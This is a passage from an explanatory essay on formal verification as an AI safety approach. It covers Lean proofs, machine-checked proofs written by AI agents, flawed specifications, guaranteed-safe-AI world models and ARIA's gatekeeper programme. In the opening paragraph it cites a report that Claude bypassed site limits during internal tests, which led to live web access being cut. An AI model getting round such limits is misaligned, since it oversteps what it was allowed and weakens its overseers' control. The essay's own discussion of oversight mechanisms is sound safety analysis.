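A formal rule can keep a test from reaching a real site. A program between the model and the internet could block every form submission during a test, without judging whether any particular tip is true. Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). If the block works, no test can send anything to a real site, whatever the model's weights are. However, those tests can no longer show how the model behaves on the live web, and the rule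 is no use to a customer who wants the model to fill in forms.

### In Lean, a theorem is a type

In Lean, the language that LeanGuard uses for its policies, a type can state a whole theorem. A proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. Here is a very small example:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The theorem is that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The proof, on the second line, must have the type `q ∧ p`, which appears after the last colon on the first line.

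A proof of "p and q" is a pair whose first part is a proof of p and whose second part is a proof of q. The theorem starts from such a pair, called h, so `h.1` has type p and `h.2` has type q. The proof builds the pair `⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which has type `q ∧ p`. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because its first part is a proof of p where the type requires a proof of q.

Other kinds of statement work the same way. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. This requires types that can refer to values, such as `n + 0 = n`. TypeScript's type system is far less expressive. It can require a function to return a number, but not to return the largest divisor of its input.

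A small program called the kernel does the final check. It compares each expression with its type, regardless of who wrote it or how. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the kernel works correctly. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry` or assume an extra axiom, but Lean has a command that lists any such gaps and axioms a proof relies on.

So it does no harm here if nobody can follow how a language model reaches a proof. The model can guess or search for days, and at worst it finds no proof. Every expression of type `q ∧ p` proves the theorem, whereas nearly all the commands that fit the toy refund grammar are wrong for a given customer.

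### Two very large proofs

In 2026, AI agents used this arrangement on two of the longest arguments in mathematics.

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, using a large body of modern number theory. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher.

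The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic pieces from which finite systems of symmetries are built. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

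Dozens of language model agents produced these proofs, and people can rely on the results without knowing how the agents reached them. Constrained decoding gives no comparable assurance for ordinary text.

Papers in ordinary mathematical prose lack this protection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. Lean would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in it. If any of the three withdrawn papers had code, the error must have been outside what the code proved, for example in the formal statement or in prose the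 code did not cover.

### Reading the statement

The kernel checks that a proof matches its statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy. The formal version needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and it fits on a line or two:

```
∀ n a b c : Nat, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Some mistakes in a statement can be noticed because they make it impossible to prove. If the author forgot to require that a is positive, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no search would find a proof. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because it can still be proved. If the author required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and the theorem would have a trivial proof that established nothing about the intended claim.

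The statement of the classification is harder to read, because it depends on the definitions of the 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups in the list. If a definition left a group out by mistake, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. If the definition of one family were so loose that it included every finite simple group, the proof would be easy and worthless. Anyone relying on the theorem can skip the proof but has to understand these definitions or trust someone who does.

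A shop could make the same kind of mistake with a much simpler rule. Suppose it wants a proof that a refund never exceeds the customer's payment, and an engineer writes this condition in Lean:

```
payment - refund ≥ 0
```

If both amounts are natural numbers, the condition is always true. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 30 − 50 as 0. The kernel would accept a proof of this condition for a program that refunds $50 on a $30 order. The engineer should have written `refund ≤ payment`.

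Specifications of software can also leave out part of what people want. A programmer might ask for a function that takes a list and returns one in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A kernel checks the proof against the specification, so people don't need to understand how a language model produced the code and the proof. But if the model also writes the specification, the kernel can't catch an omission like this one.

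### From theorems to actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this arrangement to AI systems that act in the world. It requires three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof that people can audit that the system meets the specification according to the world model

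Suppose a neural network steers a robot cart around a warehouse. The world model has three assumptions: the cart's sensor detects any obstacle within one metre, the obstacles do not move, and the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second. The specification is that the cart never hits anything. A cart that brakes from speed v at rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so at any speed below 2 metres per second it stops within a metre. A simple program can enforce that speed limit, and the proof then covers every decision the network might make, even if nobody understands how the network makes them.

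The guarantee does not have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of possible assurances, from testing through bounds on the probability of harm to complete proofs. The world model can also allow for uncertainty by including many possible worlds instead of one. A guarantee might then take this form:

P_w(harm) ≤ ε for every w in W

Here W is the set of worlds the model allows, and P_w(harm) is the probability that the system breaks the specification in world w. For the cart, W could include every floor on which the brakes work at the assumed rate or better, and ε would be zero.

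But if the floor is wet and the brakes slow the cart by only 1 metre per second every second, the cart needs two metres to stop from the speed limit and can hit a box that it detected a metre away. The proof contains no error, but the wet floor was not in W.

If the real world has a probability δ of lying outside W, the total probability of harm is at most ε + δ. A verifier can reduce ε but not δ. In mathematics, it can reduce ε to zero, and there is no δ because a theorem about numbers doesn't need a model of the physical world. For a physical system, if engineers prove that ε is one in a million but think there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong, their bound on the total probability of harm is still about 1%.

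### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such systems through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the programme centres on a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the actions of other AI systems against a world model and a specification, and allows only those that come with a proof of safety. Advanced AI would help people write the world models and find the proofs. Electricity grids are among the plan's possible first uses, because better control could save a lot of money and engineers already have good models of the equipment.

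The programme paid for research in category theory because a world model has to combine different kinds of mathematical description. For an electricity grid, engineers describe the flow of power with continuous equations, the weather with probabilities and the control software as a machine that jumps between states. A proof about one part has to remain valid when that part joins the others. Category theory, which DisCoCat applies to sentences, studies this kind of composition in general.

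The programme's early theoretical projects included *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, led by Sam Staton at Oxford, and *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*, led by David Jaz Myers, which is about how to assemble models of large systems from smaller ones. In *Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams for Categories of Probabilistic Processes*, Fabio Zanasi at University College London looks for equations between diagrams of random processes. With a complete set of equations, a program could prove that two diagrams describe the same process by rewriting one into the other, much as in the rewrite explanations for DisCoCirc.

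This mathematics could make it easier to build large models and to check that their parts fit together, but it is not evidence that a weather model is accurate.

### Can anyone prove that a model of the world is right?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal methods cannot give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and people can check whether those symbols describe a warehouse, a power station or a human body only by measuring, which introduces errors. Dickson concludes that formal methods will at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the world.

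The threats that worry people most also seem to be the hardest to model. Advocates of provable safety have suggested machines that synthesise DNA only when given a proof that the result is harmless. Dickson replies that such a proof would need a model of how the DNA could affect human bodies, which is far beyond current biology. It would also need a formal definition of "harmless", which would have to settle whether a sequence counts as harmless if it makes one person in a million ill, or if it is safe unless combined with another.

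Dickson is right that a proof cannot establish its own assumptions. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI already allows for this, since it makes every guarantee relative to a world model. The two sides disagree about how much such a guarantee is worth.

One reply is that a cautious model is usually enough, even if it is inaccurate. The designers of the cart could assume that the brakes slow it by only half a metre per second every second. The speed limit then falls to 1 metre per second, and the proof also covers the wet floor. This makes δ smaller but the cart slower. Caution helps less with the assumption that obstacles do not move. If people may step out from behind a shelf directly in front of the cart, no speed limit above zero can prevent every collision. The designers would have to change the warehouse or accept a weaker specification, such as a limit on how hard the cart can hit someone.

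Aviation also provides a good precedent. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They determined the positions in which its advice is provably safe, under explicit assumptions about how the aircraft move. When they compared this result with the system then in development, they found cases where the system's advice conflicted with their theorem. The assumptions were simpler than real flight, but the proof was still useful because it identified particular cases that needed the developers' attention.

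A further reply is that every safety argument depends on some model of the world, and writing that model down at least lets people criticise it. When a company trains an AI system on examples of good behaviour and then tests it, the assumptions about which situations will arise are hidden in the choice of examples. An explicit model can also be checked against events while the system runs. If the cart's measured braking is weaker than the model allows, the cart can slow down before it meets an obstacle. This helps with errors that show up gradually, but not with those whose first sign is an accident.

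These replies are convincing for carts and aircraft, where sensors can measure the few relevant quantities and people agree on what counts as a collision. They are much weaker for an assistant that reads email and fills in forms. Proving the Philadelphia tip harmful would require a world model that covers how detectives respond to tips, how a false lead would hinder them, and how the victim's family would feel. No one has such a model, and a cautious version would forbid almost every message.

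Specifying which actions such systems can take is more promising than specifying which consequences are acceptable. "No test may submit a form to a live website" is a rule about the software's own connections, and engineers can check it without modelling how the police work. Proofs about computer systems also rest on assumptions, for example that the hardware works and that every message goes through the program that blocks submissions, but these are much easier to examine than assumptions about people. If the assistant's job is to send messages, however, a rule about actions has to let some of them through, and whether a particular message is true or kind then depends on the model.
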